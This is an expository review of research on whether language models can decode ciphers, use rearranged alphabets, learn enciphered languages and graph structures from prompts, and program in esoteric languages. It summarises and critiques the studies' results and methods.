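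The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences written in a shift cipher with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. At every other shift it got less than 3% right, including 2% at a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 got 21% right at 13 and none at any other shift. The three shifts that GPT-4 decoded most often are also the most common in web text. Tutorials often use a shift of 1 as the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. The tokenizer cuts ciphertext into odd fragments at every shift, so tokenization alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 did so much better at 3 than at 2.

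Accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was as English text. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of a set that McCoy and colleagues had made by substituting unlikely words and shuffling the result. One sentence in that set was "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 could also give a fluent answer that was completely wrong. At a shift of 8, it decoded "But this time, there may also be another reason" as "Say what you, think and then be silent."

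McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If *z* is the ciphertext and *x* is a possible original, then

*p*(*x* | *z*) is proportional to *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*x*).

When the shift is known, *p*(*z* | *x*) is 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for all others, so how common the sentence is shouldn't matter. A model that has learned the shift only roughly will give several sentences a nonzero *p*(*z* | *x*), and *p*(*x*) then favours the most common one.

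The following year, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated the test with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). It did much better, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. On ordinary sentences, it was about as accurate with the rare shift of 12 as with the common shift of 13, but on less probable sentences it was more accurate with 13. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens for 12 than for 13, even when its accuracy was nearly the same. Familiarity with a cipher therefore still helped, partly by reducing how much reasoning the model had to do.

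### Why a shift of 13 stands out

For most shifts, it is hard to separate familiarity from difficulty. A shift of 1 is common but also easy, because each letter moves only one place. A shift of 25 is just as easy, because it is the same as moving each letter one place the other way. A shift of 13 is the hardest by this measure, because it moves each letter the farthest, but it is also by far the most common.

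In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) used shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, to separate what models remember from their ability to follow a procedure. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode encrypted seven-letter strings. The original strings ranged from common words, such as "mariner", to nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it got nothing right for most shift sizes. When it decoded one letter at a time and wrote down each result, its average accuracy was 32%.

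With the letters written out, accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, and it recovered towards 25. We would expect this if the model moves along the alphabet in the shorter direction, with some chance of a mistake at each step. Some of GPT-4's mistakes came from confusing the two directions. But accuracy jumped at 13, where this procedure should work worst. The other two models showed similar patterns.

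GPT-4's written steps help to explain the jump. The table gives the number of strings out of 100.

| Shift | Strings | All written letters right | Final answer right | Final answer right despite wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common words | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 13 | Common words | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13 | Nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |

When GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, it wrote the right letters in its intermediate steps less often for a shift of 13 than for a shift of 4, but its final answers were right more often, so it wasn't better at the procedure. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that with a shift of 13 it could also go directly from the ciphertext to the answer, because its training data contained so many examples of that shift.

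Some of the corrections were probably guesses. If the written letters spell "staz", a model may answer "stay", which helps when the original is a common word but hurts when it is nonsense. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote all the letters of 21 nonsense strings correctly and then gave the wrong answer for 14 of them. Guessing doesn't easily explain the 19 nonsense strings it corrected at a shift of 13, so these are the best evidence of memory. GPT-4 probably hadn't seen those whole strings before, but it may have remembered how shorter pieces look at that shift.

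GPT-4 was also nearly perfect at the same task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. Much of the difficulty seems to have come from converting between letters and their positions in the alphabet. Giving it a table of those positions helped but did not remove the errors or the jump at 13.

GPT-4 needed to write down the intermediate letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter but print an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as when it answered directly. This is expected, because a transformer performs a fixed number of steps per token.

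### Alphabets in a new order

A similar question about letters and positions led to a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most kinds of letter-string puzzle. In a typical puzzle, the solver sees "abcd" become "abce" and has to change "ijkl" in the same way. Most people answer "ijkm".

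Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in training. They reordered the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt, and also used changes of two letters where the original puzzles used one. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most types of puzzle.

Researchers call this a counterfactual task, a term from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which also tested models on arithmetic in base 9. A general procedure should work about as well under the new conditions as under the usual ones, while a procedure tailored to the usual conditions should do worse. GPT-4 and the other models in that study usually did better than chance under the new conditions but worse than under the usual ones, so they probably used a mix of general and tailored procedures.

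Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test of analogy puzzles with 263 people and three GPT models. Some puzzles used an alphabet with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and others replaced the letters with an ordered list of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with the changed alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did worse, especially with symbols.

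Harder puzzles are less informative. On puzzles with one added complication, such as doubled letters or a reversed sequence, people were right only 36% of the time, so there was less room for a difference.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new alphabets test something besides analogy. For example, in an alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t n*, "bfzt" might become "bfzn". They argue that a solver must convert the letters to their positions (6, 7, 8, 9) and notice that the last has become 10. This requires counting along a list, which language models are bad at.

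Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave letter puzzles to a January 2024 version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The model usually wrote code to look up the letters' positions, without being told to. With code, it was about as accurate as people, while GPT-4 without code did much worse. Results on a second, newly made alphabet were almost identical, so the model had not simply memorised the published puzzles.

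Although GPT-4 with code did about as well as people, it still made many errors. Webb and colleagues' error count implies that it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with a one-letter change and 30 of 60 with a two-letter change. It solved none of the 20 that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, although in 16 of them its answer followed another rule that also fitted the example. It solved only one of the ten puzzles that extended a sequence by a two-letter jump. In the other nine, it assumed the jump was one letter instead of using code to check.

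Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation because one doesn't need to know that *t* is the ninth letter of a rearranged alphabet to see that *n* comes after it. The models also seemed able to follow the new order. GPT-4 was right every time when asked for the next letter and at least 97% of the time when asked for the previous one.

This is a strong reply for one-letter changes. GPT-4 could look up the next letter, so a failure to count is a poor explanation for its errors on those puzzles. Counting may matter more for two-letter changes, although people also found these harder.

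In the experiment with code, the two versions of GPT-4 also differed in how much they could reason before answering. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary version to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length and typically did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the reasoning rather than the ability to count. Testing a version that could reason in words but not run code would have separated the two effects, but they did not report such a test.

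The two sets of results are compatible. The drop in accuracy shows that the models relied on the ordinary alphabet, but it doesn't show which part of the task went wrong. The recovery shows that GPT-4 could find many of the rules after turning the letters into numbers, in effect writing its own translation from an unfamiliar code into a familiar one. This is a weaker ability than reasoning directly in the new alphabet, and it is weaker evidence of what the model can do without tools.

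New symbols did not always cause trouble. Lewis and Mitchell also tested puzzles in which the solver fills in a missing cell in a three-by-three grid of digits. GPT-4 got 81% right with digits and 79% with symbols, while people got 72% and 70%. These puzzles mostly require noticing which cells match. Lewis and Mitchell left out the ones in which digits count up or down, because the symbols have no order. GPT-4's accuracy fell much further, to 48%, when the missing cell was no longer always in the bottom right corner, a change that did not hurt people's accuracy.

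### Learning a substitution from examples

In the tests above, the prompt includes the rule or the new alphabet. It is harder to tell whether a model can work out a code from examples alone, because the model may succeed by recognising a familiar task. A model given a few reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" can guess that the task is to judge their tone, even if it can't read every word.

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of replacing tokens in a prompt, to distinguish learning from recognition. They replaced some of the tokens in a set of labelled examples and in a final unlabelled one. In one version, each of these tokens always had the same replacement. For example, "I bought it because of the reviews" became "I sink it householder substance Woodward Bean", and "Woodward" replaced "the" throughout the prompt. In the other version, they picked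 a new replacement at random each time a token appeared.

Both versions replace the same tokens and leave the same ones readable. They differ only in that the consistent version has a pattern to learn. The substitutions are random, so the model can't have learned them in training. If it does better on the consistent version, it must have used something in the prompt.

To make the pattern learnable, Fang and colleagues swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency, left punctuation unchanged, and chose examples that contained replaced tokens from the final question. The tasks were judging whether a review is positive (SST-2 and Amazon), choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag), and deciding what a word refers to (WinoGrande). The table gives accuracy with 20 examples for two sizes of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024.

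| Test | Vocabulary replaced | 8B, random | 8B, consistent | 70B, random | 70B, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50% | 58.3% | 63.1% | 71.8% | 76.9% |
| Amazon | 60% | 64.7% | 72.3% | 77.7% | 82.0% |
| HellaSwag | 30% | 29.7% | 31.9% | 39.6% | 42.2% |
| WinoGrande | 10% | 53.7% | 55.5% | 70.1% | 71.4% |

The consistent version was easier in every row. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion weights and all four tests, it was easier in 13 of 16 cases, equal in one and slightly harder in two. The largest gap was 9.5 percentage points, for Qwen2.5 on HellaSwag. The gaps were about the same size for Llama 3.1 8B with and without instruction tuning.

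On the review tests, the gap grew with more examples. For the smaller Llama, it was 4.7 points with five Amazon reviews and 10.1 with 50. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the gap stayed small however many examples the model saw. The gap was largest when about half of the vocabulary was replaced. With less replaced, there is little to decode, and with nearly everything replaced, the task becomes almost impossible in either version.

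The larger Llama was more accurate overall, but the gap did not grow with model size. On Amazon reviews with 20 examples, the gap was 4.3 points for the 70-billion-weight model and 7.6 for the 8-billion-weight model. With 50 examples, the gaps were 3.7 and 10.1 points. This may be because the larger model gets more from the words that remain readable, which leaves it less to gain from the cipher. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how well a model could learn a code if it had to.

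The gap also doesn't show that the models translated anything. If a consistent cipher always replaced "terrible" with "Slovenia", then "Slovenia" might appear mainly in negative reviews, and a model could learn that it goes with "negative" without connecting it to "terrible". Under the same kind of cipher, a HellaSwag question about a piano would still share a token with the answers that mention the piano, while random replacement would usually destroy the match. In both cases the model learns from the prompt, as Fang and colleagues claim, but it doesn't need to decode the text.

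They looked for decoding inside the smaller Llama by checking which tokens its layers ranked as likely just before a replaced token. As the prompt included more uses of a consistent replacement, the model came to rank the replacement above the original. Random replacements produced no similar trend. They call this evidence weak. The replacement had appeared many times in the prompt and the original had not, so a model that simply favored repeated tokens would show the same trend.

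### Learning a language from the prompt

Translating a review requires much more understanding than classifying it, which may require understanding only a few words. Some researchers have tried to teach models a rare language by putting a dictionary or grammar book in the prompt. These experiments are hard to judge because few experts can check the translations, and the model may have seen some of the language in training.

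In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by enciphering ten well-documented languages: German, Turkish, French, Spanish, Telugu, Hindi, Marathi, Vietnamese, Czech and Polish. In each language, they shuffled the consonants among themselves and the vowels among themselves, so the words still looked pronounceable. The Spanish sentence "Esta es una frase de ejemplo" ("This is an example sentence") became "Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó". In the prompt, they introduced the enciphered Spanish as Serra, a newly discovered Romance language. They could turn anything a model wrote in Serra back into Spanish and score it with good tools.

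Their main tests used GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, on 100 texts per language. They added help to the prompt in stages:

1. dictionary meanings for the words in the text;
2. three translated examples, chosen because they resembled the text;
3. dictionary entries for the basic forms of the words, such as "come" for "came";
4. the part of speech, tense, number and other features of each word;
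5. a short description of the language's word order and grammar.

Without any of this, GPT-5.1 produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original. For a Marathi sentence about not even needing a library, it wrote "The wise river carries stories to the distant mountains."

Translation into English generally improved as the prompt included more help, but it remained far worse than translation from the same languages without the cipher. For one of the measures, another language model listed the errors in each translation. A minor error added 5 penalty points, a major one 10 and a critical one 25, up to a maximum of 25. Even with all the help, only 11.9% of the translations into English received fewer than 25 points.

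That figure may somewhat understate the quality of the translations, because five minor errors in a paragraph count as much as one that ruins it. Bafna and colleagues also found that the scoring model was sometimes too strict. But when they read a sample themselves, they too judged the translations unusable for practical purposes.

Writing in the new language hardly improved. Only 1% of translations from English beat the worst score, and on measures that account for meaning, GPT-5.1 did little better than a program that looked up each word and kept the English order. A reader who knows most of the words in a sentence can often work out how they fit together. A writer also has to choose the right endings, order and idioms, which the prompt only outlined. For example, GPT-5.1 translated "In other words" into enciphered French as the equivalent of "Dedans autre mots" ("inside other words"),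 where a French speaker would say "autrement dit".

### Could the model have broken the cipher?

GPT-5.1 knows French well, so it could have avoided learning the new language by recognizing it as enciphered French. Bafna and colleagues tested whether the model could do this on 150 texts from five of the languages. They told it to guess the original language, work out the cipher, decipher the text and then translate it.

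The model failed at each stage. It consistently mistook enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for English, though it often recognised Polish. Its deciphered text had almost nothing in common with the original. Its translations scored 36 on a measure of matching letter sequences, compared with 42 when it simply used the dictionary and other help, and 61 when the text was not in cipher.

Bafna and colleagues attribute this partly to the large amount of ciphertext that codebreaking requires. But the ideal solver described earlier needs only about 28 letters of English, and most of these texts were paragraphs, so they probably contained enough information to find the key. The harder part was probably searching for it. Bafna and colleagues left step-by-step prompting for translation to later work, and they acknowledge that a model with suitable training or instructions might break such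 ciphers.

The failure makes the main experiment more useful because it means that GPT-5.1's gains came from the dictionary, examples and grammar, much as they would have with a new language. The imitation is not perfect, because a real unknown language often shares words with its neighbours, and the cipher hides these shared words. A model might therefore do better with an undocumented Romance language than GPT-5.1 did with Serra.

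### Help from a related language

When Bafna and colleagues used Google Translate to build a better dictionary, with a meaning for nearly every word, including its inflected forms, translation into English improved for most languages. For German, the score on a measure of meaning rose by more than 10 points. Translations into the enciphered languages were still mostly nonsense.

A related language helped more with writing. To translate an English sentence into enciphered Hindi, Bafna and colleagues first had it translated into Marathi. They then asked GPT-5.1 to translate the Marathi into enciphered Hindi, using a dictionary and examples that linked those two languages. They did the same with French and Spanish.

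This works because Hindi and Marathi have similar sentence structures. Both put the verb at the end, so even a word-for-word translation from one to the other has roughly the right order. They also share many idioms. The first step, between languages the model or Google Translate already knows, therefore handles most of the difference between English and Hindi, and the new code requires only a simpler conversion.

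In side-by-side comparisons, Bafna and colleagues preferred the word order of the translations that had gone through a related language. The automatic scores rose only slightly, because many other errors remained. The method helped Hindi and Marathi more than French, whose word order is already close to English. It also needs a good dictionary between the two related languages, which most rare languages lack.

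Bafna and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 exam questions, logic problems and story endings in the enciphered languages. Translated examples improved its accuracy, but grammar notes did not. It did best when it translated each question into English and then answered the English version, even though it had the same dictionary, examples and grammar notes either way.

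## When a model has picked up a new structure from its prompt, can it use it?

A language model can learn from a long prompt how a set of words is arranged, and its internal vectors can come to reflect that arrangement, but it may still be unable to use it for a new task. Most of the cipher experiments measured only accuracy, which can't show whether a model failed to find a structure or found it and didn't use it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to examine the model's internal representations and change them.

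### Tracing a graph

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a long list of words by starting at one and repeatedly stepping to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour. Llama-3.1-8B read the list and had to predict the next word. The prompt never mentioned a grid, and the words' usual meanings did not help. Two lists that follow the same path through different words are re-encodings of each other, so the task tests whether a model can learn what familiar symbols stand for in a new code.

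The score is the total probability that the model gives to the current word's neighbours. In a later replication, it reached about 0.90 after roughly a thousand words.

To see what had happened inside the model, Park and colleagues averaged each word's vectors from a late layer over its recent appearances and plotted the averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis. Once the list was long enough, words that were neighbours on the grid were also neighbours in the plot. The same happened when they arranged words in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest, but in a late layer they were on opposite sides, as they were in the ring.

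The results were different for words that already have a strong order. When the ring was the days of the week in scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the normal week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. But the model's predictions switched to the new order as the prompt grew longer. A model's predictions therefore do not always follow the most visible structure in its vectors.

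### Energy minimisation

Park and colleagues measured how well the vectors fitted the graph with a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

*E* = Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖², over all neighbouring words *i* and *j*.

Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" stand in a line in that order, and each word's vector is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If "car" and "bird" swap numbers, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5. In Llama, the energy fell as the prompt got longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues propose that the model in effect minimises this energy as it reads, and that the resulting arrangement lets it predict well.

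Giving every word the same vector would also make the energy zero, but the plots show that this didn't happen. Park and colleagues prove that if the vectors minimise the energy while staying spread out in several directions, their first two principal components will match a spectral embedding, a standard way of drawing a graph. In Llama, the match was close for the grid and the ring, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 (1 is perfect), and looser for a hexagonal grid, at about 0.75. This fits their hypothesis, but the theorem doesn't rule out other processes that would produce the same picture.

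### Is the map a by-product?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes such a process. Consecutive words in the list are always neighbours, so a model can succeed just by predicting words that have followed the current word earlier in the list. Language models have a well-known mechanism for this, the induction circuit, which combines two kinds of attention head (the units that make up each layer's attention part). Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the position after it. Induction heads then use this information to find what followed earlier appearances of the current word.

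Arditi switched off different sets of Llama's 1,024 heads. The scores are approximate.

| Heads switched off | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

With the 32 induction heads switched off, the plot still showed a clear grid, although the score had fallen by more than half. Switching off the previous-token heads broke up the grid. Arditi explains this by noting that these heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. In a simulation, 16 random vectors showed no pattern at first, but adding the average of its neighbours' vectors to each one made the grid appear. On this account, the map is a side effect of copying, and energy minimisation isn't needed to explain it. The simulation doesn't explain why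 the grid appears so late in Llama, since the previous-token heads are active from the start.

### Changing the map

We can test whether the model's predictions depend on the map by altering it. In a small experiment, Park and colleagues moved the current word's vector to another word's position on the map by changing only its first two principal components. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% when they changed nothing and 16% when they made a random change.

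Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the map instead. Erasing the three dimensions that held most of it lowered the score from 89.4% to 69.5%, while erasing three random dimensions had no effect. Also switching off the 32 strongest copying heads lowered the score to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance.

These results suggest that the map plays some part in the predictions, but they don't show that the model uses it *as* a map. Copying requires information about which word came before, and if the mixing puts that information in the same dimensions as the map, erasing those dimensions would disrupt copying too. Moving "apple" to the position of "sand" might also just make the model look up what followed "sand".

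In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate copying from knowledge of the structure. They ran Llama on a walk over a grid and a walk over a ring, both ending at the same word, and put the final vector from the grid run into the ring run. In the late layers, this made the model favour the word's neighbours on the grid, including some that had never appeared next to it in the ring prompt. They conclude that copying and structural inference both contribute. However, those pairs could have occurred in the grid prompt, and a vector from a late layer may already contain a prediction copied from that prompt.

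The result of their second test is harder to explain as copying. They calculated the average difference between grid and ring vectors and added it to vectors in new ring prompts. This closed about 45% of the gap between the two sets of predictions, while random vectors of the same size did almost nothing. The effect was much weaker for pairs absent from the prompt, so copying still seems to matter a great deal.

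There is better evidence that models use such structure in some other tasks. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support* (2026), models inferred concepts from descriptions after seeing a few examples, and interventions indicated that a set of dimensions formed in context contributed to their answers. A better test for the grid is a question that the model can't answer by copying.

### Using the map for another task

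In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "deployable" in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and "inert" if it does not. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and OLMo-2-13B, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. All four models could form vectors that reflected the arrangement of the words.

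The first test changed the task only slightly. In one condition, the list of words was the beginning of the model's answer, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the list was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens. The models reliably predicted a valid next word in the first condition. They struggled in the second, and longer lists didn't help, even though their vectors reflected the arrangement about as well as in the first.

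The second test, adaptive world modeling, requires an answer that the list doesn't directly provide. The list is followed by several pairs of words that follow a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid", and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. The open models did poorly throughout. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for one-step and two-step rules on the four-by-four grid.

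Even 40% is not much better than guessing. For the one-step rule, a model could pick any word that had appeared next to the given one and be right 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, the six example pairs and the new word use up 13 of the 16 words, and none of these can be the answer. A model that guessed among the other three would also be right a third of the time.

To test whether the models had failed because they couldn't work out the rule, Lepori and colleagues replaced the list with the coordinates of every word. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models got more than 75% on the four-by-four grid, so difficulty with the rule did not fully explain the failures. The vectors for words in the example pairs also reflected the grid less well than the vectors for the same words in the list. The models had formed a map while reading the list but largely failed to carry it over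 to the part of the prompt where they needed it.

### Reasoning models

A model that reasons in words could write the map down instead of relying on its vectors. Lepori and colleagues gave the second test to four models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), using lists of 1,500 steps or pairs. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy dropped sharply on grids.

Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a list, they often recognised a grid of the right size, but the grading didn't require them to put any word in the right place. Telling them the size of the grid and the general form of the rule improved their accuracy but didn't make it perfect. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in working out the full map and putting it in a form they can reason with.

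Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens usually lowered its accuracy, but turning off reasoning in Flash sometimes raised Flash's accuracy substantially. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash may then have relied on its vectors instead of faulty written reasoning.

### Worked demonstrations

Later models can do much better on grids if the prompt starts with solved examples. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved problems before the final question. Each problem had its own list of 48 to 80 fruit names, several pairs that illustrated a two-step rule, and a correct answer. The fruits were in different places each time, so a model couldn't reuse an earlier map.

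All nine models tested improved with demonstrations. With 32 demonstrations and no written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right. Demonstrations on graphs of a different shape also helped. Leaving out either the lists or the rule pairs removed much of the benefit, as did replacing the correct answers with random ones.

Some of the improvement came from learning to eliminate the words already used. To measure this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the list in the final question, which hides most of the information about which words are neighbours. The accuracy of three open Qwen3 models hardly fell, so they were probably relying mostly on elimination. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other closed models did clearly worse with the shuffled list, which is good evidence that they used the structure.

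### Constructing a map and using it

Matsutani and colleagues distinguish constructing a representation from using it to predict. To measure construction, they trained a linear probe, a simple function that converts each word's vector into a few coordinates and classifies words with nearby coordinates as neighbours. In a middle layer of the smallest Qwen3 model, the probe's AUROC for identifying neighbours on the four-by-four grid was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16, compared with about 0.5 for random vectors. The demonstrations didn't improve the model's map of the grid, but they moved it to partly different dimensions. They also improved how well the words in the rule pairs fit the map. Lepori and colleagues had found that the map was degraded for those words.

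To measure use, they erased the dimensions that the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they erased equally large random parts of the vectors. Averaging their results for three Qwen3 models on five graphs gives these typical reductions in the probability of the right answer:

| Part erased | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
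| Map | 8% | 8% |
| Random dimensions | 16% | 6% |

Erasing the map did more harm relative to the control with demonstrations than without them, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 cases. Matsutani and colleagues take this as evidence that demonstrations make models use the map more. But by this measure, the average harm from erasing the map stayed the same, and only the control changed. On another measure, which compares each loss of probability with the original probability, erasing the map tended to do more harm after demonstrations.

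The erasure was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe on the smallest model still scored about 0.7, so these figures may understate how much the predictions depend on the map. The researchers could examine the vectors of only the open models, where elimination explained most of the improvement. The closed models, whose vectors are available only to the companies that run them, gave the best behavioural evidence of using the structure.

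### Finding out why a model failed

A successful probe shows that a simple predictor trained on the right answers can use the structure. The model's later layers had no such training and may not be able to use it. An unsuccessful probe is also inconclusive, because the model may store the structure in a form that a linear function can't extract.

Stating the structure outright, as Lepori and colleagues did with coordinates, helps narrow down why a model fails. If the model still fails, it probably has trouble with the task itself. If it succeeds, it had either not found the structure before or not used it, and interventions can help show which. Erasing the structure tests whether the model needs it, as long as there is a control for general damage. Inserting it tests whether it is enough to change the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes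 earlier experiments of this kind, in which a vector from a prompt with examples let a model do the same task on a prompt without any. Similarly, one could copy the word vectors from a prompt with demonstrations into one without and see whether the model starts to answer correctly.

The right remedy depends on why the model fails. A model that hasn't found the structure may need more data in the new code. Longer lists didn't help the open models that had already formed a map, but solved problems with different maps helped the closed models use theirs.

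## How far do tools and feedback make up for an unfamiliar notation?

A strong agent that can run code can almost completely make up for an unfamiliar programming language. An agent here is a language model that can edit files, run commands and see the results. The best evidence comes from two studies of the same problems, published in March and June 2026. When models had to write the unfamiliar code from a prompt, they solved at most 11% of the problems in any language. The best agent later solved nearly all of them, and in the hardest languages it wrote Python programs that produced the unfamiliar code.

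### Five deliberately awkward languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. They asked models to solve each one in five languages that people invented as puzzles or jokes:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which work on a row of memory cells.
- Befunge-98 lays a program out on a grid, and the computer can move through it in any direction.
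- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the characters' insults and compliments stand for numbers.

All five languages can express any computation that Python can, so every problem has a solution in each. A program had to give exactly the right output on six tests to count as a solution. The strongest models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript.

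Every prompt included documentation for the language. Some also included three solved examples, and others let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the results of running it. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, solving 9 of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with this feedback. No model solved anything outside the easiest 20 problems. Scores were low even though the feedback showed the expected outputs for the same six tests used for scoring.

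The *EsoLang-Bench* website gives the best model's overall accuracy as 3.8%, which seems to be an average over the five languages, while 11.2% is the best result in a single language. The 3.8% doesn't quite match the published tables, where the best model with its best kind of prompt solved 17 of 400 problems, or 4.25%.

It is also unclear which models produced these scores. The current version of the paper attributes them to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but an earlier version reports identical scores, in every language and with every kind of prompt, for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The newer models would be very unlikely to match the older ones on every score.

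### Why the examples helped so little

Sharma and Chopra report that the solved examples raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Their table implies a smaller gain, from 26 solutions in 2,000 attempts to 31. *EsoLang-Bench* concludes in its ICLR abstract that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not teach it anything new.

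This is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. The paper lists the examples under the same numbers and titles as three of the 80 test problems, so a model should have been able to solve those three by copying. Only two of the five models solved three or more problems in Brainfuck, and none solved any in Whitespace. If models didn't reproduce an answer that was in the prompt, we can't infer much from their scores about how well they learn from examples.

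Examples can help more when the new language is close to a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra report that *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) found that examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% on Pyth, a terse language based on Python.

### Do rarer languages produce different errors?

A program can fail with a compile error (the interpreter rejects it before running it), a runtime error (it crashes or never finishes), or a logic error (it runs but gives the wrong answer). Sharma and Chopra argue that models make mostly logic errors in the less rare languages and mostly compile errors in the rarest, because they have seen too little of those languages to learn their grammar.

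The table lists the languages from most to least common, by the number of GitHub projects tagged with each. Python has 684,596 such projects. The error shares come from the website, except the one for Whitespace, which is based on the paper's finding that no program compiled.

| Language | GitHub projects | Most common error | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | Logic, 83.9% | 6.2% |
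| Whitespace | 125 | Compile, 100% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | Runtime, 93.4% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | Compile, 74.6% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | Runtime, 59.2% | 2.5% |

Brainfuck and Unlambda fit the argument, but some other languages on the list do not. No Whitespace programs compiled, although Whitespace is less rare than Befunge-98, and most programs in Shakespeare, the rarest language, passed the grammar check. The sources also conflict on Befunge-98, since the earlier version of the paper describes its errors as mostly logical.

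Models probably failed at Whitespace for a separate reason. They kept adding visible text, such as an introduction in English, even when prompted not to, and the interpreter rejected it. Sharma and Chopra ruled out the tokenizers as the cause by checking that they could reproduce a correct Whitespace program exactly.

### Agents that can run code

The earlier version of the paper also tested two coding agents. OpenAI's Codex solved 11 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck, and Anthropic's Claude Code solved 10. Most of their failures on the easy problems involved reading or printing whole numbers.

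*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) gave six agents much more freedom. Each worked through the 80 problems in order, kept its files from one problem to the next, and could run programs as often as it liked. It could submit up to three solutions per problem and learned only how many of the six hidden tests each one passed. The prompt described the language but contained no solved problems. Sharma and colleagues left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

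| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
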